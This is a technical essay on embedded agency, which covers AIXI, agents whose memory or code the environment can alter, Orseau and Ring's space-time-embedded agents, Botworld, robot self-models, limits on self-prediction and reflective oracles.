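### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

Another reply is that every learner makes mistakes, and an agent can try something, find that it causes damage, and do better next time. Many theories of reinforcement learning support this by assuming that the agent can eventually recover from any action. For example, Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other.

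An agent that has crushed its own processor can't try again, so this assumption excludes the case in dispute. AIXI doesn't need the assumption. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI covers a much broader range of environments than standard frameworks do, so it can consider worlds with traps it could never leave. But considering such worlds doesn't reveal which actions are traps, and AIXI may not be able to find out safely.

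Even repairable damage to memory can be a problem. Suppose the robot forgets the code, fails to open the safe and gets a new code the next day. If the heat also erased its memory of being in the hot room, it can't connect the failure with the heat and may make the same mistake again. The same theories usually assume that the agent keeps a reliable record of its mistakes.

A self-model lets an agent use indirect evidence about dangers to itself. If a robot knows its memory is on a chip and sees a gas ruin another machine's chip, it can infer that the gas would ruin its own. But a self-model doesn't remove the problem of traps. Without such evidence, the robot may not know that the gas corrodes chips, and could find out too late. Bensinger accepts in the comments that including the agent in its own world-model may be necessary for reasoning well about self-modification, but is not enough without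 plenty of representative data.

### When leaving the agent out does no harm

The equivalence between embedded and ordinary agents that Lewandowski and colleagues proved for worlds such as the Game of Life gives an exact condition under which the omission is harmless. Let X be the cells that serve as the agent's inputs, and Θ its internal state. Let bᵏ(Θ) be the surrounding cells whose values help determine the internal state k steps later. For a single cell, these are its 8 neighbours when k is 1, and the 24 cells around it when k is 2. The condition is that, for some k,

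bᵏ(Θ) = X

The world can then reach the agent's internal state only through its inputs, so the agent can treat the world as an ordinary environment.

The robot in the hot room fails this condition. Its thermometer is an input, but heat also reaches its memory directly through the casing. If the designer insulated the memory well enough, heat could affect the robot's internal state only through the thermometer, and leaving the memory out of the robot's world-model would do no harm in this respect. Similarly, a simulated game can usually affect the program playing it only through the program's inputs.

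The omission can also be harmless when the condition fails. If the detour had the same 30% risk as the hot room, the true values would be 80 for the hot room and 78 for the detour, so the robot would still be right to choose the hot room. If the detour has no risk, the hot room is still the better choice as long as its risk is below 2%. Ignoring such risks gives the robot false expectations about its future but doesn't change its decision.

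Even an agent that meets Lewandowski and colleagues' condition differs from AIXI. They prove that an embedded agent always has a finite internal state, whereas AIXI never forgets anything. A well-insulated robot with a small memory might overwrite the code to the safe with newer data, so it would need to plan for this by writing a note.

An agent's computation can also affect the world in ways the agent doesn't count as actions. Soares's agent destroys its prizes with the heat from its processor, even though nothing has interfered with its memory or program. To predict this with an ordinary environment model, the agent would have to count that heat as one of its outputs and choose how long to compute the same way it chooses any other action.

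## Adding memory, code and hardware to the modelled world

A robot that may forget the combination to a safe could plan better if its world-model had a variable for the memory that holds the combination. Theorists have added parts of the agent to the modelled world in stages, first its internal state, then its stored memory, its program and the machine that runs it. Each stage lets a model represent new kinds of failure but removes an assumption that made dualistic models easy to use.

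### An internal state that only observations can change

A Cartesian world model keeps the boundary between agent and environment but describes both sides of it. It has a set of environment states, a set of observations, a set of internal states and a set of actions. Three functions connect them:

- execute(e, a) gives the next environment state e′ after the agent takes action a in state e.
- observe(e′, a) gives the agent's next observation o.
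- orient(o, i) gives the agent's next internal state after it receives o in internal state i.

Any of these functions can be random. The agent chooses its actions with a fourth function, decide(i), which the basic model leaves out.

The orient function lets an agent predict its own forgetting, which AIXI can't do. Suppose the robot can store only the last three numbers it has read, and it will pass four numbered doors on the way to the safe. The model predicts that the robot will have forgotten the safe's code by the time it arrives, so the robot can see the value of writing the code down.

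The drawback is that the agent may no longer be able to act on its belief state, which can take infinitely many values. An agent with finitely many internal states may be unable to store it exactly, so its best rule can earn less reward than the best policy for the same environment in an ordinary POMDP.

The model also represents damage awkwardly. Internal states change only through orient, which needs an observation as input. If heat coming through the casing erased the robot's memory, the designer would have to count the heat as an observation that orient turns into a blank memory, and do the same for every other kind of damage. A larger version of the model includes decide, so the agent can compare whole rules for acting, but its choice of rule still can't change how it observes or remembers.

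### Memory that the environment can alter

In their work on memory, Orseau and Ring let the environment write the agent's entire memory at every step. An environment that keeps an accurate record adds the latest action and observation to the existing memory. Others may delete part of the memory or replace all of it. In this model, the environment cannot change the agent's program.

An agent with unlimited computing power can detect some of these changes. If it is deterministic, it can work out what it would have done after each observation in its memory. A recorded action that it would not have taken proves that the record is counterfeit.

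But an environment can avoid this test. It could let the agent act for ten steps, delete the last five from the agent's memory, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. Every action left in the record is one the agent would have taken, so the agent never notices.

A reliable clock would let the agent detect missing steps, but not an invented history of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can keep substituting such histories for the real one if the agent's behaviour eventually becomes predictable, as it can for agents that seek rewards or accurate predictions. They think a knowledge-seeking agent could be fooled only finitely many times, because its actions are too hard to predict, but they acknowledge a gap in this argument.

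An environment that can alter an agent's memory can also make it necessary for the agent to choose at random. Suppose the environment puts the memory of an agent with two actions into a certain state, records which action the agent takes, and from then on gives a reward of 1 only for the other action. After each failure, it restores the agent's memory to that same state. A deterministic agent repeats its action every time and never gets a reward, while an agent that tosses a coin gets one half the time.

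Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average reward as 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. Their construction gives 1 − 1/|A|, because every action except one earns the reward. The two figures are equal when there are two actions, but with more than two, random choice has a larger advantage than Orseau and Ring state.

They then define the value of a policy for an agent that takes these changes into account:

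V(h) = Σₐ π(a | m) Σₒ ν(o | h, a) [γₜ u(o) + V(h, a, o)]

Here h is the true history, m is the agent's present memory, ν is a possible environment, u(o) is the utility of its output o, and γₜ is the weight of time step t. The output o becomes the next memory. The environment responds to the true history, but the agent's action depends only on m. The robot can now represent a future in which heat has erased the code and the robot has to act without it.

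In return, the agent loses the certainty about its past that AIXI relies on. To judge which environment it is in, it must estimate how likely each possible environment was to produce its present memory. That likelihood depends on its earlier actions, which depended on earlier memories that it may no longer have. Orseau and Ring stop this regress by treating all past sequences of actions as equally likely.

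This discards some of what the agent could know about itself. Suppose an environment simply writes each action the agent takes into the agent's memory. A record of ten particular actions, each one of two options, then gets a probability of 1 in 1,024 at that time step, even if the agent's policy would always have produced it. The agent doesn't know the time either, so it needs a further rule for weighting early and late steps. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

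Real machines may be less exposed than this. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) thinks it more realistic to assume that the agent has a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change. The agent could keep a secret key there and use it to compute a check value for data stored elsewhere. The check would reveal a change to the robot's copy of the safe code, but it would not restore the code. The check would also give the robot a reason to protect its secure memory, and the robot would need a model of at least this part of its hardware to plan how to protect it.

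### Code that the environment can read and rewrite

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study environments that can read and write an agent's program, a condition they call "mortality". In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring add memory that can also be altered. They call an agent **space-embedded** if its code and memory both lie in the environment.

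At each step, the agent's current program πₜ chooses an action a and proposes a program π′ to run next. The environment returns an observation o′ and the program πₜ₊₁ that will actually run. If o is the previous observation, h the history before this step and h′ the history after it, the value of the current program is:

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, π′ | o) Σ ρ(o′, πₜ₊₁ | h, a, π′) [γₜ u(h′) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′)]

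The first sum covers everything the agent might do, and the second covers everything the environment might return, with probabilities given by ρ. The last term is the value of the program that the environment returned, which may differ from the one the agent proposed. AIXI's formula maximises at every step, whereas here maximisation happens only once, when someone chooses the initial program with the highest value.

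Suppose the shortest way to the safe leads through a workshop, where there is a 30% chance that a technician will replace the robot's program with one that opens the right safe only 10% of the time. Opening the right safe earns 100. This route is really worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, so the robot should prefer a longer route worth 95. A dualistic robot values the workshop route at 100 and takes it. A space-embedded agent could in principle also predict improvements, such as people giving it new sensors or more efficient code, which Orseau and Ring say AIXI cannot do.

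If an environment can read an agent's code, there is no general guarantee that the agent will perform well. For any reward-seeking agent, there is an environment that reads the agent's code, gives that agent a reward of 0 forever, and gives every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments.

An ordinary environment with a trap could also punish an agent forever for its first action, but it would punish every agent that took that action. An environment that reads code can treat two agents differently even if they always act alike. One program can still have a higher average value than another across the environments that a designer considers likely, so the result doesn't show that all programs are equally good.

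The space-embedded model keeps one unrealistic assumption, that an unlimited computer outside the environment runs the agent's program and returns the result immediately, however long the calculation would take on a real machine. The model can represent a technician editing the robot's code, but this assumption prevents it from representing a slow processor.

### An agent that the environment computes

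Orseau and Ring remove this assumption by having the environment compute the agent as well. They call such an agent **space-time-embedded**. The agent is now a part of the environment's state, like a section of the tape in a Turing machine, and the same laws govern it as govern everything else. Its value is:

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ_πₜ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

In this equation, πₜ is the state of the agent's part of the environment at step t, and ρ gives the probability of that state after the earlier ones. The equation no longer has separate terms for actions and observations, because both are just changes in the environment. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value within a length limit. Without that limit, the best program might be infinitely long.

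Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square block of cells, and the cells around it may be in any state. Some cells in the block form a pattern called its "heart". The utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 once it is not. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, can enter the block and destroy the heart. The best starting block is the one whose heart survives longest on average.

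For example, suppose half of the possible surroundings send a glider through an undefended heart at step 100, and the other half at step 900. The undefended heart lasts 500 steps on average. A block that can destroy the early glider but falls apart by itself at step 700 lasts 700 steps in either case, so it has a higher value. With enough cells, the best block might detect gliders and learn to avoid them.

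The block doesn't have to contain a representation of its utility function, or any model of itself. Orseau and Ring say that the best agent may or may not deal with self-reference, depending on what works best in its environment. As with the traditional thermostat, the designer can be the only one who has the complete model. A theory that places the agent inside the world therefore doesn't imply that the agent's own world-model should include the agent.

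The agent's boundary also becomes uncertain. Its heart may drift from its original cells, and the rest of the block may mix with its surroundings. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write the initial program make a genuine choice, although those programmers are part of the environment too. Orseau and Ring accept that this approach may be a step backward for narrow tasks, because the agent's behaviour is harder to reason about.

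The table shows which of the robot's problems each model can represent directly.

| Model | New data overwrite the safe code | Heat erases the code | A technician replaces the program | Heat slows the processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian world model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alterable memory | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Space-embedded | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Space-time-embedded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

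The equation behind the last row gives a designer little help, even though that row looks best. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight into" ρ, which stands for the universe we live in, and Hibbard objects that their framework provides no way to calculate it. AIXI has a rule for learning from its percepts, whereas the space-time equation has no separate observations from which an agent could learn. Hibbard instead proposes an agent that learns an approximate model of itself from its own history.

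Wyeth and Hutter accept that space-time embedding seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring allow ρ to be a mixture of possible worlds, weighted by what people already know. This would make the equation well defined, but the designer would still have to find out which initial programs lead to good futures, and that is most of the problem of building an intelligent machine. The framework has been more useful as a starting point for theory. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a similar model to study how an agent could reason about its own future behaviour.

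### Decision processes in which the agent can change

A more practical approach is to embed only some parts of the agent. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, describes an agent as a set of sensors, a set of available actions and a "brain", which is its learning rule and what it has learned. The transition function takes the environment's state, the agents and their actions, and returns the next state and the next agents. It can therefore remove a camera, add a tool, change a learning rule or delete an agent.

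Miles tested this model in a grid of ten by ten cells, where an agent received a reward of 1 each time it reached a goal. One cell contained "whisky", which permanently raised the agent's rate of random action to 90%. Ordinary Q-learning could not learn to avoid it. Miles then added "java", which set the rate back to 5%, and Q-learning learned to drink the java and avoid the whisky. When Miles also added "soap", which erased everything the agent had learned, Q-learning again earned little reward. It could recover from a change in its behaviour only while its memory was intact.

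In Miles's own algorithm, just-copy-it, the agent tests each change on a simpler copy of itself. It watches the copy's rewards for a fixed period (1,000 steps in Miles's pseudocode) and accepts the change if the copy earns more per step than the original did. The agent learned to avoid the soap and usually avoided the whisky. In one run it drank the whisky because the copy had been lucky. It also consistently refused a camera that let it see farther, because the extra information slowed the copy's learning too much for the test period.

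In another test, agents sorted files on a simulated computer that also contained three programs. One gave the agent a better sorting method, another took away its ability to sort, and the third erased what it had learned. Just-copy-it ran the helpful program and avoided the harmful ones. A Q-learning agent that could run programs eventually lost its ability to sort and earned nothing more. A Q-learning agent that couldn't run programs did reasonably well with its original method.

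Just-copy-it needs almost no self-model, because it observes the effects of a change instead of predicting them from facts about its own program. But Miles had to give it special actions for making and deleting copies, and sensors that detected upcoming changes. It would fail if the soap could also erase the memory of an agent watching from a distance, or if a harmful change took longer than the test period to have an effect.

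The model can also represent sensors that read another agent's brain. Miles applies the model to a well-known puzzle in which a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert. The driver can tell with 98% accuracy whether she will pay him once they reach the city, and he leaves her behind if he thinks she won't. Survival is worth 1,000,000 to her and paying costs her 20. A hitchhiker whose program makes her pay has an expected reward of about 980,000, compared with 20,000 for one whose program makes her refuse. Refusing would save her 20 once she was in the city, but her program also affects whether the driver takes her there.

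Miles treats each sensor, action and brain as a single unit. To represent a scratched camera, for example, the transition function has to replace the camera with a different one, which the agent's brain treats as entirely new. Rewards come from outside the world, so nothing in it can tamper with them. The model also permits circular definitions. For example, two sensors can each be defined to report the other's output, and then both outputs are undefined.

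### Botworld

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built Botworld to study similar problems. Botworld is a grid whose squares can contain robots and items. Each robot has a small computer that runs a limited number of operations per step of the game, and a better processor allows more. Robots can build other robots from parts, take them apart, and inspect the contents of their computers. A player's score depends on the items held by all robots in the player's home square at the end. A player's program can therefore succeed by spreading to several robots, even if the original robot is gone.

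In one simple game, another robot inspects the player's robot and rewards it only if it is running the program "do nothing ever". A robot whose sophisticated program decides to stay still gets no reward, although it behaves the same way. A model that includes only the robot's actions can't explain this difference, because the reward depends on the robot's code.

*Exploring Botworld* describes the system as a tool for reasoning about theories of AI, intended mainly for complex agents in simple games. Its value is in making the problems concrete, since the basic robots supplied with it follow fixed instructions and don't reason about themselves. Botworld simplifies the hardware. Other robots can read or destroy a robot's computer, but the computer gives off no heat, and no robot can examine or repair it below the level of its registers.

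### Robots that estimate their own bodies

Physical robots can already learn useful models of their bodies. *Resilient Machines* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints that had to discover how its parts fitted together. It began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. An algorithm then produced 15 candidate models that could explain the data, and searched for a new movement on which their predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the algorithm used the result to improve the candidates.

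After 16 movements, the robot used the best model to work out how to walk forward. Bongard and colleagues ran this procedure 30 times and compared it with two methods that chose movements at random. The robot was more likely to find the correct arrangement of its limbs when it chose movements that would distinguish between its models. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. Starting from its previous model, the robot inferred that the leg was shorter and developed a different gait that still moved it forward.

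Learning to walk again by physical trial and error can take hundreds or thousands of attempts. This robot instead did most of its testing in simulation, running about 250,000 trials of its candidate models. The distance it actually moved differed from the distance predicted, partly because friction is hard to model. The candidate models described only limbs and their connections, so the robot could identify a broken leg but not a fault in its memory or processor.

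A robot can recover from damage without a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-models with methods that search directly for a working policy, without first finding out what has changed. Those methods often depend on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulated undamaged one. A self-model can handle much larger changes, and the robot can then use general-purpose control methods.

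Experimenting with a damaged body can make the damage worse, which is a practical example of an irreversible mistake. The method in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) therefore avoids random test movements. The damaged robot walks with its normal gait while a motion sensor records how its body moves, and an algorithm compares the recording with simulations of probable damage. This is safer than choosing movements for the information they provide, but it relies on the designers having included the right kind of damage in the simulations.

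A robot that learns from a camera must also work out which object in the picture is itself. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid that distinguishes its own body from several others by finding the one that moves in response to its commands. It then builds a three-dimensional model of that body, which it can later update. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur and noise in images made robots worse at estimating their own shape, at planning and at recovering from damage. Cleaning up the images and separating the robot from its background restored performance to nearly its original level.

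A self-model can match the images well and still be wrong about the body. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in the positions and directions of their joint axes. The models produced images of similar quality, but their average errors in predicting the hand's position were 34.19 mm and 2.49 mm. The more accurate model used independent measurements of the hand's position to locate the joints.

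On a real arm, Chen and Tan's self-model had a median prediction error of 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the standard model. This didn't make the arm's movements more accurate. On the 12 targets that both models could reach, the median error was 6.0 mm with the self-model and 4.8 mm with the standard one. In simulation, whichever model the planning software used predicted that the hand would end up within about 0.03 mm of its target, but the actual errors were 2.3 mm and 7.6 mm. A robot that checked its plans only against its own model would not have detected these errors.

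## Whether an agent can hold a model of itself

The four-legged robot's self-model described only its limbs. A designer might want a robot's world-model to cover the whole machine, including its memory, its program and the model itself. People give three main reasons for thinking this impossible. The model would not fit in the robot's memory, the robot would not have time to work out what the model implies, and the robot could react to the model's predictions in ways that made them false. These are separate problems, and a bigger memory, for example, would not stop the robot from reacting to a prediction in a way that made it false.

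### Size

Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." They reason that an agent is part of its environment, so a complete model of that environment would have to contain a complete model of the agent. That self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

An agent can't, in general, hold a complete record of its own running state. Suppose a robot has 1,000 bits of memory and tries to store an exact copy of their current values. The copy would fill the entire memory. If a designer added another 1,000 bits to hold it, those bits would also be part of the robot's state, so the copy would be incomplete. Compression can help if the memory is mostly blank or repetitive. It can't work for every state, because 1,000 bits have 2^1,000 possible combinations, and a shorter record has too few possible values to distinguish them all.

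The argument fails for the agent's program. A program that prints its own source code is known as a quine, and it doesn't need an endless series of copies inside copies. The same trick works in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can reproduce itself without containing a full copy of itself. One example is *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows it will write out the whole line again, because the line uses a copy of half of itself twice, once as text to write and once as text to quote. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that a programmer can rewrite any program so that it first reconstructs its own source code and then uses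 that code as data. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that the same technique gives two programs access to each other's source code. On an ordinary computer an agent may not need this technique, since its program is already in memory and the processor can read it like any other data.

A short description can also specify a very large world. The rules of the Game of Life take a few lines, although the grid is infinite. If the starting pattern were simple, an agent made of cells could store both the rules and the pattern, which together would exactly describe a world that included the agent. Demski and Garrabrant accept later in their discussion that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. Their claim about size therefore applies to a model that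 lists every detail of the present state, not to a description from which someone could in principle calculate those details.

Approximate self-models can be much smaller still. The four-legged robot managed with a few numbers for each limb.

Memory limits what any embedded agent can do. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an embedded agent's capacity is at most the size of its finite internal state space, so it cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. For example, an agent with ten internal cells, each black or white, has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it can't perform a routine that takes 2,000 steps to repeat. This bound applies to everything the agent stores or does, not just to self-models, and more memory raises it.

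Lewandowski and colleagues also tested agents that observed only their own actions, so they had only themselves to predict. They rewarded each agent for behaviour that a continually learning predictor could predict but a frozen one could not. An agent with an ordinary nonlinear network could not keep this up, and its actions had no predictable structure. An agent with a purely linear network succeeded by producing slowly changing waves of action, and did better with more layers. The experiment shows that an agent's own behaviour can be hard for it to predict even when nothing outside the agent affects it. However, the predictor was a simple linear one, so the experiment provides little evidence about what more capable self-models could achieve.

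### States that an observer cannot tell apart

Thomas Breuer's *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) turns the size argument into a theorem by proving that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem applies to classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes the classical result to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

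Suppose a robot keeps its records in 3 bits, and 5 more bits describe everything else, including its motors and the rest of its memory. The whole system then has 2^8 = 256 possible states, but the records have only 8, so each setting of the records is compatible with 32 states on average. Whatever code the robot uses for its records, it can't use them to tell all 256 states apart.

The theorem assumes that the observer is only a part of the system and that what it can distinguish depends on its own state, much as in the situated-automata account of knowledge. The theorem doesn't determine which states the observer will be unable to distinguish. For example, a robot could record its battery, temperature and program version, and leave out only the scratches on its casing.

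The word "present" also matters. A robot could copy its memory to an external disk at noon and spend the afternoon studying the copy one page at a time. It would learn a great deal about its state at noon, but by then its state would have changed. An outside observer might also be able to distinguish states that the robot cannot. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* makes a similar point about whether an observation was perfect. A second observer could perhaps check this, but a third would then have to check the second.

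### Time

An agent with enough memory to store an exact description of itself may still not have enough time to run it. Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, makes this argument about agents that test many hypotheses, as AIXItl does. If an agent runs every hypothesis up to l bits long for up to t steps, it needs about 2^l × t steps, because there are roughly 2^l such hypotheses. A hypothesis that simulated the agent would have to reproduce all of this work in only t steps.

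If l is 20 and t is 1,000, for example, the agent takes over a billion steps, but no hypothesis can run for more than 1,000. Doubling t doesn't help, because the agent then takes twice as long too. Allowing longer hypotheses widens the gap. Even if one hypothesis perfectly described the agent's own program, the agent would always stop running it long before it produced a prediction.

A program that always simulates its own decision before deciding will never decide, because the simulated program starts a simulation as well, and so on. Two programs that simulate each other have the same problem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups holds poison by considering what his opponent thinks he will think. The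 economist Ken Binmore made the general point in 1987 that a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, can predict its opponents' behaviour perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

However, prediction doesn't always require simulation. A program that adds up the numbers from 1 to a billion takes about a billion steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer in three. Similarly, the joint model of the reset-and-hold controller needed only five states. Taylor's argument therefore shows only that a short, fast hypothesis couldn't predict the agent by running it step by step. Such a hypothesis might still predict the agent correctly by using a shortcut. No general method can find such a shortcut for every program. Taylor thinks that understanding how a small computation can reason about a much larger one would solve a large part of the problem.

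An agent could try to avoid the problem by learning to directly predict whatever it cares about, without considering its own program. Soares's agent might learn from experience that the box destroys its prizes after any long computation. Taylor objects that this leaves out facts about the agent's code that affect the outcome. If a technician installed a new search routine, the agent could not tell from past experience that it would run for hours. The agent would have to reason about the code, or find out by running it and losing the prizes.

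### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors, and a module inside it forecasts which one it will choose. If the robot reads the forecast and always goes through the other door, no definite forecast can be correct, even if the module has unlimited memory and time. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar case, in which someone tries to map an unfinished road, but the builders will see the map and choose a route that proves it wrong.

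Self-reference causes a contradiction only when the agent's response rules out every available forecast. If the robot always went through the door that the forecast named, either forecast would be correct. A forecast could also be correct if it stayed sealed until after the robot had chosen. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, points out that control engineers routinely design systems that take account of the effects of someone's learning a prediction, and he rejects the claim by some writers that this is impossible.

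Wolpert's own theorems show how far this kind of contradiction extends. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert argued that devices for observing, predicting and remembering share a mathematical structure, and called anything with that structure an inference device. Let U be the set of possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions on U. X(u) is the way the device is set up in history u, which usually includes the question it has to answer, and Y(u) is its answer, "yes" or "no". Let Γ(u) be some fact about the history, such as whether the sky is cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ of that fact, it has a setup x such that:

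if X(u) = x, then Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ

To infer the state of the sky, the device must have one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and one that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?"

Wolpert proves that every device has something it can't infer, such as its own answer. To infer that answer, the device would need a setup in which it answered "yes" exactly when its answer was "no", which is impossible. So it can't correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?"

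The proof requires only that the device is part of the universe it describes, that it can give both answers, and that its answer is correct in every history in which it has the relevant setup. The theorem doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or any limit on computing power. It holds even if the device answers after the event, or if someone has put the correct answer in its program. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that a sufficiently powerful intellect could predict everything from complete knowledge of the present. No intellect inside the universe could do this, even if the universe were deterministic.

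Under a second theorem, two devices can't both infer each other if people can set them up independently, in any combination. In Wolpert's example, Bob must say whether Alice is thinking "yes", and Alice must say whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". If both were right, Bob would be thinking "yes" exactly when Alice was, and Alice would be thinking "yes" exactly when Bob wasn't, which is a contradiction. Adding a third device to supervise them doesn't help, because the whole group then counts as a single device with its own unanswerable question. Wolpert has a related result for devices that are only probably right, which concerns the product of two devices' error probabilities and is similar in form to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

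These theorems limit self-models much less than they may seem to. They prove that a device can't have a guaranteed answer to every question, and the example in the proof is a question about the device's own answer. They still allow a robot to answer every question about its battery, its temperature or the text of its program. They also allow another device to predict the robot, as long as the robot can't predict that device in return.

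### Why AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class because the class contains only computable environments and AIXI is uncomputable. If its predictor were computable, a programmer could write an environment that ran the predictor, checked which of two percepts it gave the higher probability, and produced the other one. The environment would then be computable too, so it would be among AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI would eventually learn to predict it. But the predictor could never give the next percept a probability much above one half. This contradiction shows that the predictor can't be computable.

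Simply adding more powerful environments to the hypothesis class doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a designer adds environments that can use a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. An agent that could learn all of these environments would need a stronger oracle, so it would again be outside its own class. Demski and Garrabrant describe the result as a hierarchy, in which each type of machine can answer questions about the types below it but not about its own type.

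AIXI therefore has no grain of truth when its world contains another AIXI. It still predicts almost as well as the best computable predictor, even in a world that isn't computable, because a Bayesian predictor's total loss in bits exceeds that of any of its hypotheses by at most log₂(1/w), where w is the hypothesis's starting weight. For example, if a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, AIXI's total loss is at most 10 bits more than that hypothesis's, however long the history is.

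But Demski and Garrabrant warn that without a grain of truth, the agent's probabilities for its hypotheses can oscillate forever, its estimates can be badly off, and it may misidentify causes. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well, rather than just predicting well, all assume a grain of truth. The problem also affects joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter have to treat joint AIXI's actions as if an adversary chose them, because the process that produces them is outside its hypothesis class.

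Game theorists knew this difficulty as the grain of truth problem. The aim is to find a large class of strategies that includes a best response for any player who is uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in a given round by defecting, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

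Some strategies cooperate until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects an opponent to use one of these strategies does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect. This response is itself one of these strategies, so the class contains its own best responses. If someone adds "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. Until 2016, theorists knew only small classes that contained their own best responses, and had several proofs that larger classes could not have various desirable properties.

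### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around the hierarchy. A **reflective oracle** is an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Each query names a machine M and a number p, and asks whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p. For machines that always finish and output 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

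- If the probability is greater than p, it always answers "yes".
- If the probability is less than p, it always answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any probability of "yes".

A contrary machine can use quining to ask the oracle whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5. It then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

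| Oracle's probability of "yes" (q) | Machine's probability of outputting 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always "no" | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | always "no" | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any mixture | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | always "yes" | No |

Only q = 0.5 is consistent. If the machine had queried the oracle about 0.3 instead, q would have to be 0.7, so that the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.3. The machine can't refute the oracle, because its queries reveal only the probability of its output, not the output itself.

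A reflective oracle must give consistent answers about infinitely many machines, many of which query the oracle about one another. To prove that such an oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues consider every possible assignment of probabilities to the oracle's answers and the machines' outputs. They define a rule that maps each assignment to the set of assignments that correctly respond to it. An assignment that correctly responds to itself is a fixed point and describes a reflective oracle.

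A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point only because the oracle may randomise. If the oracle always had to give a definite answer, its answer would jump from "no" to "yes" as a machine's probability passed p, and there might be no consistent assignment on either side of the jump. Letting the oracle answer "yes" with any probability when the machine's probability is exactly p removes the jump.

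An agent can use the oracle to choose actions without simulating any agent. Suppose it has two actions whose expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, are u₀ and u₁. The agent describes a machine that would output 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 0.5. If u₀ is 0.8 and u₁ is 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers "no" and the agent takes the action worth 0.8. The utilities may depend on what other agents do, and those agents may be asking the oracle about this one. No loop arises, because each agent asks a single question and gets an answer.

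Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each agent plays heads half the time in this game, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

This first proof did not show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answer to any query, although nobody can tell in general how close the latest guess is. The program numbers all the queries. At stage k, it assigns provisional answers to the first k of them, as multiples of 2^(−k), and tests these by running the machines for k steps. If it can't extend its answers without breaking the rules, it changes earlier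 ones. It revises each answer only finitely many times, so the answers converge.

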